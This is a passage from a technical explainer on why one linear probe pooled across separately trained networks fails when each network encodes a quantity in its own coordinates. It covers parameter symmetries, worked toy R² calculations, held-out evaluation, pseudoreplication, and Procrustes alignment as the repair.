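# Why one probe fitted across separately trained networks fails to find a quantity that each network encodes

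## Probes, instances and the coordinates of a hidden layer

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that a layer produces for one input is called that layer's activations. Training determines what the individual numbers stand for, and nobody chooses this in advance. To find out what the activations contain, researchers use probes. A probe is a small model that uses a trained network's activations to predict a quantity, such as the position of an object in an image or the sentiment of a sentence.

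Probes often work well on one network but often fail when a single probe has to serve many separately trained networks, even if the networks have the same architecture and training data and perform equally well. Such networks are instances of one recipe that differ in their seed, the random number that sets a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training data. Each instance can encode the same quantity in its own coordinates, so the failure of a shared probe does not by itself show that the instances have learned different things.

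### A probe as a direction

A hidden layer (any layer between input and output) with n units produces n numbers per input. One can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space with n axes, one for each unit, so that a thousand inputs become a cloud of a thousand points. Suppose the inputs are pictures of a ball, and the ball's horizontal position rises steadily as one crosses the cloud in a certain direction. A linear probe finds that direction. Its prediction is

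ẑ = w · h + b,

where h is the vector of activations, w is the direction, with one weight per unit, and b is an offset. To predict a category, the probe computes one such score per category and converts the scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave these classifiers the name "probes" and compared them to thermometers at many points in a network. Fitting one leaves the network's own weights untouched.

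For a category, the natural score is accuracy on inputs that the probe did not train on. For a number it is usually R², again on unseen inputs:

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)².

Here z is the true value and z̄ its mean. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a probe that always guesses the mean has an R² of 0, and there is no lower limit. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, fitted a probe for the number of distracting phrases in a sentence and then tested it on data unlike its training data. R² was −12.3, so the squared error was 13.3 times that of guessing the mean. A probe with a negative R² can still carry information about the quantity. In the same study, probes for the nesting depth of brackets had negative R² on unfamiliar sequences, but their predictions correlated positively with the true depths, so they got the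 order roughly right even though the values were wrong.

A high probe score shows that a quantity can be decoded from a layer, but not that training put it there. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two known quantities through random, untrained networks and fitted linear probes to the result. R² was close to 1 once the layer had about 100 units, because with enough random features, almost any smooth quantity is a weighted sum of them. Showing that training made a difference therefore requires a comparison with an untrained network. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend another common control, which is to fit the same probe to random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains.

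Low scores have caused more trouble. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, collected statements from earlier studies that treat a failed probe as proof that the information is absent, among them "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, because the probe may be too weak to extract information that is there. A single probe fitted across many networks may also fail because each network encodes the quantity along a different direction, even if a linear probe could read it in every network separately.

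A probe's success or failure, on one network or on many, shows what can be read from the activations and how, but not whether the network uses it. The standard test for use is to remove the decoded information and see how the output changes, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations into a large dictionary of learned directions and deleted some of them. Deleting directions that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers, while deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 percent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in an image model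 that counts objects, where some middle-layer activations influence the answer although a linear probe can barely decode the count from them.

### Three things that "pooled" can mean

The literature uses "pooled" for designs with little in common. Stacking is the one that causes problems with coordinates. The experimenter shows N inputs to each of K instances, records n activations for each input, and puts them all in one table with K × N rows and n columns, then trains one probe on the whole table. Column 7 holds the activations of unit 7 from every instance, although nothing in training makes these units correspond.

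With language models, pooling more often means combining the activations of a single text. A language model produces one activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the "pooling probes" in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) average or otherwise summarise these vectors before making a prediction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that a direction fitted at the last token does worse in every case when it is applied to all tokens and the maximum score is used. In this kind of pooling, all the vectors come from one network, so column 7 is the same unit throughout.

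The same goes for combining datasets within one model. Tiwari and colleagues used twelve sets of statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, with a negated version of each topic. The subject matter varies, but every activation comes from layer 20 of the same trained model. If a probe fails across these datasets, the cause has to be how that model represents the different subjects. A probe fitted on stacked instances, however, can fail even when the subject matter doesn't vary.

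### Different activations, same outputs

Unit 7 in one instance has nothing to do with unit 7 in another, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show why. Suppose both are tanh units, which map any number to a value between −1 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and that for some input they produce 0.8 and −0.3. If the output layer multiplies these by 3 and −2 and adds the results, the output is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0.

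Suppose we swap the two units, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The activations become −0.3 and 0.8, the outgoing weights become −2 and 3, and the output is still 3.0. If we instead keep the original order and reverse the signs of the first unit's incoming weights, its bias (the constant that the unit adds) and its outgoing weight, the unit produces −0.8, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The output layer multiplies this by −3, so the output is again 3.0. The outputs match for every input, so no test of them could tell the three networks apart. But a probe that reads off the first coordinate, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, returns 0.8 in the original network, −0.3 after the swap and −0.8 after the sign flip.

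A change to the weights that leaves every output as it was is a symmetry. In the notation of *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), a network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a nonlinearity σ satisfies

W₂ σ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x)

for any reordering P of the hidden units. The identity holds because σ acts on each unit separately and in the same way, so it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it. Sign flips work for any odd function, tanh being the usual example. ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, have a different freedom: one can multiply the weights into a unit by any positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number.

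A layer of n tanh units has n!·2ⁿ equivalent versions, because its units can be put in n! orders and given 2ⁿ patterns of signs. For n = 10 that is 3,628,800 × 1,024, or about 3.7 billion. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, give the conditions under which this count is exact for a network with one hidden layer. Every unit must respond to the input and contribute to the output, and no two units may be copies of each other up to sign. Each version is then a different setting of the weights, and no other setting of the same n units computes the same function. In deeper networks the counts for the layers multiply, so two layers of ten tanh units have at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ versions.

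All of these versions have the same outputs, and so the same error on the data, which means that training does not favour any one of them. This is the simplest case of non-identifiability, in which several internal representations satisfy the training objective equally well on the same data. The random seed determines which version a network ends up with. Starting weights usually come from a distribution that treats all units alike and is symmetric around zero, so every reordered or sign-flipped starting point is as likely as the original. If the units are reordered at the start, ordinary gradient training produces the same final network with its units reordered in the same way. Exact symmetries are only part of the problem, because two trained instances seldom compute exactly the same function and may differ internally in ways that relabelling units cannot correct.

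### Rotations and other linear maps

Swapping two units exchanges their axes, and flipping a unit's sign reverses its axis. A rotation mixes the axes, so each new coordinate combines many old ones. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) shows in a few lines of code how a network can cancel a rotation. If the hidden vector is multiplied by a rotation matrix Q and the next layer's weights are multiplied by the inverse of Q, the two cancel. The same is true of any invertible matrix M, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others, as long as the next layer applies M⁻¹.

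The next layer can thus adjust easily to a transformed vector. The restriction comes from the layer before, which has to produce that vector with its own weights and a fixed nonlinearity. A layer with no nonlinearity can produce any invertible transformation, but one with elementwise nonlinear units mostly cannot. Suppose two ReLU units receive 1 and −1, and so output 1 and 0. Rotating the output by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the inputs first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. No change to the incoming weights makes the two results agree for every input. A plain network with elementwise units therefore allows reorderings of the units, plus sign flips or positive rescalings depending on the type of unit, but in general no rotations.

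Transformers, the architecture of current language models, restrict the choice of coordinates less. Their layers read from and add to a running vector, the residual stream, and no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream itself. The restriction comes from normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer reads it. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, works out the two common cases. RMSNorm divides the vector by a multiple of its length. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so changes to the weights can undo any of them. An uneven stretch changes the length by a factor that depends on the input, which no fixed matrix can undo. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the weights can undo only rotations and reflections that keep this direction fixed.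 Both steps usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. When the gains are unequal, Han treats a general rotation as only approximately preserving the network's outputs. Karasan gets an exact result by first moving the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, which changes no output.

Coordinates can vary even more inside an attention head, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. The comparison depends only on products between two sets of vectors, the queries and the keys. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) point out in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that a matching map of the keys can cancel any invertible map of the queries. How much coordinates can vary therefore depends on where in the network the activations come from. The fact that a rotation is possible does not show that two trained instances differ by one. Separate theorems and measurements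 are needed to establish which freedoms survive training.

### What each kind of probe tests

A linear probe can be refitted to work after a change of coordinates. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) states that when an invertible linear map, with or without a shift, turns the activations h into new activations h′, there is a linear probe on h′ that gives every input the same output as the old probe. The best achievable score therefore stays the same, although the weights that achieve it depend on the coordinates. In the two-unit example, the probe direction (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) after the swap and (−1, 0) after the flip.

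The claim that networks encode a quantity z can mean three things. The first is that a particular instance encodes z, meaning that w · h + b is close to z for some direction w and offset b. The second is that every instance encodes z, so each instance k has a wₖ and bₖ that work, but these may differ between instances. The third, much stronger claim is that every instance encodes z along the same direction, so a single w and b work for all of them.

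A per-instance probe is trained and scored on one network's activations, so it tests whether that network encodes the quantity. Fitting a separate probe to each network tests whether they all do. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) uses this design, with new linear classifiers for the networks in each of 20 pairs. A pooled linear probe has a single w and b for all the networks, so it works only if they share a direction for the quantity. A probe trained on the pooled activations of the original two-unit network and its sign-flipped twin would need a first weight of 1 for the original and −1 for the twin to recover the first unit's original value. The second unit doesn't help if it carries no information about that value.

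A pooled probe has to be tested on held-out instances, which are networks whose activations were not used to train it. In a wide layer with few instances, the probe can find a direction that happens to suit every training instance, even when those instances share no direction that would extend to a new one. Testing on unseen inputs to the same instances will not reveal this. If the probe fails on held-out instances, it has not found a common direction, and per-instance probes are still needed to test whether each network encodes the quantity.

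## Ten networks, one quantity: calculating the failure

A small idealised example shows how badly a pooled probe can do even when every network encodes the quantity well. Let y be the quantity, with mean 0 and variance 1. Instance k turns it into the activations

h = y · uₖ + ε,

where uₖ is a direction of length 1 that belongs to that instance, and ε is random noise, independent of y, with variance s² along every axis.

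Take one instance first. Multiplying h by the instance's own direction gives uₖ · h, which is y plus noise of variance s². Directions at right angles to uₖ contain only noise, so a linear probe gains nothing from them. The best probe shrinks its reading by the factor 1/(1 + s²), because part of any large reading is probably noise. Its mean squared error is then s²/(1 + s²), and since y has variance 1,

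per-instance R² = 1 / (1 + s²).

With s² = 0.1, this is 0.91. All the formulas here hold when there are enough inputs to estimate the weights exactly, so they give the scores on both training and unseen inputs.

### Two instances that cancel

A least-squares probe gets its direction from the covariance between the activations and y. When we pool two instances whose directions are u and −u, as after the sign flip of a tanh unit, that covariance is u in one and −u in the other, so it is zero over the pooled data. Any weight that lowers the error on one instance raises it by more on the other. The best-fitting probe therefore has w = 0 and predicts the mean, which gives an R² of exactly 0, although a probe fitted to either instance alone has an R² of 0.91.

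If we instead fit the probe to the first instance and apply it to the second, R² is −2.73. The predictions are nearly perfect except that their sign is wrong.

What matters in both cases is the angle between the directions. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive the corresponding rule for classification inside a single network, where a probe learns to tell squares from circles on red shapes and then has to do so on blue ones. Its error rate on the blue shapes is approximately

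Φ(−α · d / 2σ),

where α is the cosine of the angle between the two shape directions, d is the distance between the blue class means, σ is the spread of the blue scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If y in the toy model takes only the values 1 and −1, the same formula gives the error of a probe carried from one instance to another. With s² = 0.1 the error is 0.08 percent when the directions coincide, 50 percent when they are at right angles and 99.92 percent when they are opposite.

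### Ten orthogonal directions

Exact opposites are a special case. In a wide layer, random directions are nearly always close to orthogonal (at right angles). In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.04. There is evidence that real networks can behave this way. McCann (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, 2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model whose layers output vectors of 512 numbers, and could not distinguish the rotations between copies from random ones.

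So let K instances have mutually orthogonal directions. By symmetry, the best pooled probe gives all of them equal weight and reads the sum of the K directions. Consider what that sum picks up in, say, instance 3. The term u₃ · h contributes y plus noise, and every other term contributes only noise. The total is one helping of y and K helpings of noise, so

pooled R² = 1 / (1 + K · s²).

With s² = 0.1, a single probe fitted across ten networks scores 0.50, and one fitted across a hundred scores 0.09. Pooling doesn't change the networks themselves, so a separate probe on any of them still scores 0.91.

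Both results are cases of one formula. Let L² be the squared length of the average of the K directions. As long as every instance's direction makes the same angle with that average,

pooled R² = L² / (L² + s²).

Opposite directions average to zero, so L² = 0 and the probe fails completely. Orthogonal directions give L² = 1/K. If all instances share one direction, L² = 1 and the pooled probe does as well as a per-instance probe. Aligning the activations before pooling aims to achieve this.

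### The eleventh instance

Suppose someone applies the probe from the ten pooled instances to an eleventh, whose direction is orthogonal to all ten. None of the ten terms now contains y. The probe's prediction is half the sum of ten noise terms, half being the shrinkage factor 1/(1 + K · s²) for K = 10. Each term has a variance of 0.1, so the prediction has a variance of 0.25 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.25. That is added to the error of guessing the mean, and R² is −0.25. In general,

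R² on a new orthogonal instance = −K · s² / (1 + K · s²)².

The score reaches its minimum of −0.25 when K · s² = 1, as it does here. It is negative because the probe adds noise to a guess of the mean. A new probe fitted to the eleventh network would score 0.91.

An experimenter who sees a score of 0.50 can at least tell that something is wrong, but with less noise the pooled score looks fine. At s² = 0.001, the pooled R² is 0.99 for ten instances and −0.01 on the eleventh. The probe can fit all ten instances because the layer has more dimensions than there are instances, so a single direction can have the same positive overlap with all ten private directions. Summing the private directions only adds noise, and at this s² the added noise is small.

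The 0.99 is already the score on new inputs to the ten training instances, so only held-out instances can expose the problem. The experimenter fits the probe on nine instances, tests it on the tenth, repeats this until each instance has been left out once, and reports each score separately. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tests language models this way, with each model in a pool serving in turn as the target. Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, performed at chance.

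Researchers who work with data from people met the same problem earlier. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, trained classifiers to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the phone sensors of up to 30 people. When they split the records at random, so that each person appeared in both training and test data, the error was 2 percent. When they put all of a person's records in either the training or the test data, the error was 27 percent with two people and fell to about 7 percent as the classifier trained on more people. Almost half of the comparable clinical studies they reviewed had split by record.

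*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* disputes that splitting by person is the better default. It points out that if the records are independent draws from a mixture of people, leaving out a person makes the training and test data follow different distributions, so the error estimate need not converge to the right value. That objection is fair when the classifier will be used on more records from the same mixture. For the toy networks, it would apply if someone only wanted to read those ten. A claim that networks trained by a given recipe share a direction is about networks not yet trained, so it can be tested only on networks held out when fitting the probe.

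### When more instances help

Adding networks with orthogonal directions lowers the probe's score on the networks it was trained on, even though more training data usually improves a probe. Each new network has its own direction, which provides no evidence about the others. As the number of networks K grows, the average direction and the probe's weights shrink towards zero, until the probe predicts the mean for every input.

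The outcome is different if the directions partly agree. Suppose the cosine between any two of them is q. Then each consists of a common part, with squared length q, and a private part, and L² = q + (1 − q)/K. The private parts average out as K grows while the common part stays. For a new instance of the same kind,

R² = [2q(L² + s²) − q² − s²L²] / (L² + s²)².

With s² = 0.1, the scores for orthogonal directions and for q = 0.25 are as follows.

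| Instances pooled | Orthogonal, training instances | Orthogonal, new instance | q = 0.25, training instances | q = 0.25, new instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

A cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees, is enough for a pooled probe to reach 0.71 on a network it was not fitted on. As more networks are added to the training set, the training score falls and the held-out score rises until they meet. A poor held-out score from a probe fitted on a handful of networks is therefore weak evidence against a common direction. A better test is to plot the held-out score against the number of training networks and see whether it rises.

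Comparing the networks' weights doesn't show whether their activations agree. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) used fifteen seeds to train fifteen small sets of weight changes to the same frozen network. The sets were orthogonal to one another, because part of each set starts out random and barely changes in training. But the shifts they caused in the activations agreed at 0.36 after one layer and at 0.86 by the layer the experimenters read.

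### Other features, means and scales

So far each network has encoded only one quantity. Now suppose a layer has ten units and stores ten independent quantities, one per unit, each with variance 1. Instance 1 stores y on unit 1, instance 2 stores it on unit 2, and so on, with the other nine quantities shifted in the same way. A probe fitted to a single instance uses only the unit that stores y and still scores 0.91.

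The pooled probe has no unit to prefer, since each one holds y in one instance out of ten. It adds all ten, and the sum contains y, nine unrelated quantities and ten noise terms, so

pooled R² = 1 / (10 · (1 + s²)) = 0.09.

Without the other quantities, the score was 0.50. Removing the noise hardly helps, because even at s² = 0 the score is only 0.10. The other quantities act as noise for the pooled probe because they lie along directions that the probe needs for y in other instances. In a wider layer of 100 units, the ten instances could keep all their quantities on separate axes, and the score would return to 0.50. But fifty instances with ten quantities each would nearly fill a layer of 512 units.

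Differences in mean activation can lower a pooled probe's R² even when the directions agree. If two instances share the direction u but their activations centre on 2u and −2u, a per-instance probe corrects for this with its offset b. The pooled probe has only one offset, so the gap between the centres adds unwanted variance of 2² = 4, and R² drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 0.1), or 0.20. Subtracting each instance's own mean fixes this and requires no labels, but it also erases any real difference between instances in the average of y, which matters if the experimenter wants to predict that difference.

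Differences in scale also make a shared probe less accurate. If, without noise, one network produces y · u and another 3y · u, the best pooled probe has an R² of 0.80. A probe fitted to the first alone predicts 3y on the second, which is perfectly correlated with y but has an R² of −3. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) reports a case where a change of data, rather than of network, may have had a similar effect. A probe of a forecasting model's activations used weights, means and scales fitted on one collection of time series, and had a negative R² on two others. The study attributes this to the weights and standardisation failing to carry over, and notes that only a refitted probe could test whether the information was missing.

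Subtracting each instance's mean activations corrects a difference in offset, and dividing by their standard deviation corrects an overall difference in scale. Neither correction rotates the direction that encodes the quantity. In the orthogonal example, all the means are already zero and all the scales are equal, so standardising leaves the 0.50 and the −0.25 unchanged.

### Probes that recognise the instance

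A nonlinear probe can read different activations along different directions instead of using one compromise direction for all of them. In the orthogonal example with little noise, it can find the training direction along which h has the largest component and use only that component. This avoids most of the noise that the linear probe adds up, so the score on the training instances can approach that of separate probes. It does not help on an eleventh instance, where all ten components are noise.

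Even a nonlinear probe can fail completely when two instances encode y along the directions u and −u. If y is distributed symmetrically around zero, both instances produce the same distribution of activations. An activation h near 0.8u could then come from a value near 0.8 in one instance or near −0.8 in the other, and the probe cannot tell which from h. If the instances have different mean activations, however, a flexible probe can use the position of h to identify the instance and then apply that instance's direction. It has in effect learned a separate probe for each training instance, and none of these applies to a new network.

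Identifying the source is often easy. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on recorded movements identified the child with 100 percent accuracy when each child's records were in both the training and the test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found the same tendency in activations, although its groups were datasets read by one language model, not separate networks. Fomin trained linear probes on 18 datasets to detect malicious prompts. Their AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6 percent accuracy. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising one of them was enough to label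 its prompts correctly.

The temptation is greatest when the average of y differs between instances. If 80 percent of the variance in y lies between networks, a probe that recognises the network and predicts its average gets an R² of 0.80 without reading anything about individual inputs. Scoring each instance separately removes this advantage. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes the same separation for AUC:

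AUC_pooled = λ · AUC_within + (1 − λ) · AUC_between,

where λ is the share of the positive–negative pairs in which both members come from the same group. A score that depends only on the group gets exactly 0.5 within groups, however well it does overall. Bulut's groups are mathematics problems that a language model attempts several times. A probe on the first few tokens of an attempt predicted success with a pooled AUC of 0.849, but within problems the figure was 0.496. It had picked up how hard the problem was and could not tell a good attempt from a bad one.

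### One value per network

In some designs, y is constant within each instance. For example, each network might be fitted to a different person's data, and y might be that person's age. All of a network's activations then have the same label, so a per-instance probe is impossible because there is no variation to predict and the denominator of R² is zero. The only possible probe is one fitted across networks, and its sample size is the number of networks.

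A standard correction from survey and trial statistics makes this exact. As *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* sets out, observations in groups of m are worth fewer independent ones by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ICC,

where ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike the members of a group are. With groups of 20 and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. If every activation from a network has the same label, the ICC of the labels is 1 and the factor is m. Ten networks with a thousand inputs each fill a table of 10,000 rows that contains ten independent labels. More inputs give a better estimate of each network's typical activations, but they add no labels.

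Treating rows as independent when they aren't is called pseudoreplication, and it can make weak evidence look conclusive. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of two rats measured ten times each to test whether they come from a population with a mean of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027. Treating the two rats as the sample gives a p-value of 0.287 and a confidence interval from −46 to 119.

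A pooled probe in this design can also easily memorise the labels. A linear probe on n units can fit any labels to n + 1 points in general position. So we can assign random ages to ten networks with distinct average activations in a 512-unit layer, and some direction will reproduce those ages. If the noise around each average is small, the probe will also do well on new inputs to the same ten networks.

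Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues devised a test for this in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019). They shuffled the diagnoses between people, keeping all of one person's records under the same label, then trained and tested as before, with records from every person in both the training and test sets. The shuffling destroys any link between the data and the disease, so whatever accuracy remains comes from recognising people. For voice recordings of 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, classifiers trained on shuffled labels had AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC of the classifier trained on the true diagnoses fell in the middle of that range, so it had learned little or nothing about the disease. With finger-tapping data from 22 people, the classifier trained on the true labels did outperform most of those trained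 on shuffled ones. Recognition also became harder as the number of people grew.

The same shuffling can provide a significance test for scores on held-out networks, but the test is weak when there are few networks. Ten networks, five with each of two labels, allow 252 assignments of the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. Four networks allow only six assignments, so the smallest is about 0.17. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, which tested whether three fine-tuning objectives affect a model's activations differently. With one training run per objective, relabelling the runs left their statistic unchanged, so no test was possible, even though they had drawn 64 overlapping subsamples from every set of activations. Three runs per objective gave 1,680 assignments,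 and the objectives were statistically indistinguishable early in fine-tuning.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends reducing each independent run to one number before computing any statistics, with ten runs as a practical minimum and thirty as comfortable. Researchers can seldom train a large model that many times. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts training runs as its unit and treats checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements, but has only one to five seeds for many of its designs. Most published models have no second seed, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges, though it names the Pythia and OLMo 2 families among the available options. Small networks fitted to one signal each need so little compute that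 researchers can train thousands of them.

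## The same ten networks after alignment: repairing the probe and reading its failure

To repair the pooled probe in the toy example, we have to rotate each instance's activations until all ten directions coincide. Finding the rotations requires anchor inputs but no labels. Every instance processes the same anchor inputs, so each resulting activation vector in one instance has a counterpart in the others.

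Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, illustrates the problem in real networks. The thesis compares five trainings of one autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) on handwritten digits. When each network has its own two-dimensional projection, the clusters of digits have almost the same arrangement in all five. When the projection fitted to one network is applied to the other four, that arrangement is lost.

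### Orthogonal Procrustes step by step

The standard way to find the turn is orthogonal Procrustes. Take one instance as the reference and call the other one the source.

1. Run the same N anchors through both instances. Put the reference's activations in a table A and the source's in a table B, with one row per anchor and one column per unit.
2. Subtract each column's mean, so that both clouds of points are centred on zero.
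3. Form the cross-product matrix M = BᵀA. Its entry in row j and column k is the sum, over all anchors, of source unit j times reference unit k.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection), and Σ has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
5. Drop Σ and multiply the source's activations by Q = UVᵀ.

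This Q brings the source as close to the reference as any rotation or reflection can. The squared distance between BQ and A is ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2·tr(QᵀM), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the distance is smallest when the trace is largest. Han proves that this happens when Q = UVᵀ. The trace equals tr(Σ·VᵀQᵀU), which is the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU. None of these entries can exceed 1, and Q = UVᵀ makes them all equal to 1.

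Here is a case with two units and four anchors.

| Anchor | Reference, centred | Source, raw | Source, centred | Source, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (6.2, 2.6) | (1.2, 1.6) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (3.8, −0.6) | (−1.2, −1.6) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (4.2, 1.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (5.8, 0.4) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

The source's mean is (5, 1). The cross-product matrix, with semicolons separating its rows, is M = [4.8, −1.6; 6.4, 1.2]. Its singular value decomposition has U = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6], singular values 8 and 2, and V equal to the identity, so Q = U. For anchor 1, the aligned activations are 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2 and 1.2 × (−0.8) + 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.

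Suppose the quantity of interest is the reference's first coordinate. A probe with w = (1, 0) should return 2, −2, 0 and 0. On the source's centred activations, it returns 1.2, −1.2, −0.8 and 0.8 before alignment and exactly the correct values after alignment.

The singular values show how firmly the anchors determine each direction. Without anchors 3 and 4, the second singular value would be zero, and a matrix that also flips the second axis would fit just as well. Inputs that vary along that axis could then get the wrong sign. The anchors therefore have to vary along every direction the probe will use.

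### Pooling after alignment

We can align the ten toy instances with orthogonal directions using instance 1 as the reference. Instance k shares only y with instance 1, so M has one large singular value, and UVᵀ maps uₖ to u₁. Noise determines where UVᵀ maps the remaining directions, but this does no harm because the noise is equally strong in every direction and remains so after rotation. Each instance's aligned activations are then y · u₁ plus noise of variance s², and with s² = 0.1 the pooled R² rises from 0.50 to 0.91.

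To use the probe on the eleventh instance, we run the anchors through that network, compute its Q and apply the old probe. The score is 0.91, compared with −0.25 before, and we don't need to know y for any of the network's inputs. For the two instances with directions u and −u, the score rises from 0 to 0.91, because an orthogonal matrix can reflect as well as rotate. For the ten-unit layers that store ten quantities in different orders, it rises from 0.09 to 0.91.

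These figures assume many anchors. With N anchors and n units, the cosine between an aligned direction and u₁ is about 1 − n·s²/N, as long as N is much larger than n·s². For 512 units and 1,000 anchors, the cosine is 0.95, which reduces the R² on a new instance only to about 0.90. Procrustes alignment does not change lengths, so differences in scale between instances must be corrected separately.

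### Aligning to an average

When a single instance serves as the reference, every other instance has to match its noise and peculiarities. Barycentric alignment uses an average instead. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) starts with the plain mean of all the activation tables as the template. It then uses Procrustes to rotate each instance towards the template, takes the mean of the rotated tables as the new template, and repeats both steps until the template stops changing. This reduces the total squared distance to the template to a local minimum, which may not be the lowest one.

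The networks need equal numbers of columns for this, so Saha and colleagues add columns of zeros to the narrower ones. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces every network to the same number of principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most.

An average also makes it easy to add networks. Twenty networks need 20 rotations into the common space, whereas mapping each network directly to every other would take 380 maps. *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) built a common space from ten image networks, then added ten more by fitting one rotation for each and leaving the earlier rotations fixed. Linear probes carried between networks through this space were on average only 0.002 less accurate than after refitting all the rotations.

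### Other maps and what they assume

Procrustes assumes that two instances differ by a rotation or reflection, which keeps all distances between activations the same. Unit matching assumes that they differ only in the order of their units. It correlates every unit of one instance with every unit of the other over the anchors, then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. It fails in the two-unit case above because no reordering or sign flip turns (1.2, 1.6) into (2, 0).

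The only assumption behind an unrestricted linear map is that one instance's activations are a linear function of the other's. Least squares finds the matrix T that brings BT closest to A, and T may stretch some directions and flatten others. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that this is a drawback for measuring similarity, because the map can absorb differences in scale and reshape the covariance.

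A linear map also needs more anchors than a rotation because it has more freedom. Gabriel and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on five language models, with 128 texts as anchors and up to 2048 × 2048 weights in each linear map. For each new text, they mapped its activations from one model to another and checked whether the nearest of 32 candidates came from the same text. At the final layer, rotations to a common average succeeded 91 and 93 percent of the time on two sets of texts, and separate linear maps succeeded 82 and 85 percent of the time. In the middle layers, the linear maps succeeded 56 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 40 percent for rotations. With few anchors, rotations work well only if the networks are close to rotated copies of one another.

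Canonical correlation analysis finds a direction in each of two instances so that the readings along them correlate as strongly as possible over the anchors. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It assumes that what the instances share is linear, but not that a direction has the same strength in both. Achara and colleagues used a version that handles many networks to match translated sentences across ten languages. It found the right sentence 49 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for rotations, but was more sensitive to wrongly paired sentences. If there are at least as many units as anchors, the method can find perfect correlations between two tables of noise.

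### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map at all. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace the activations h(x) with a list of cosines,

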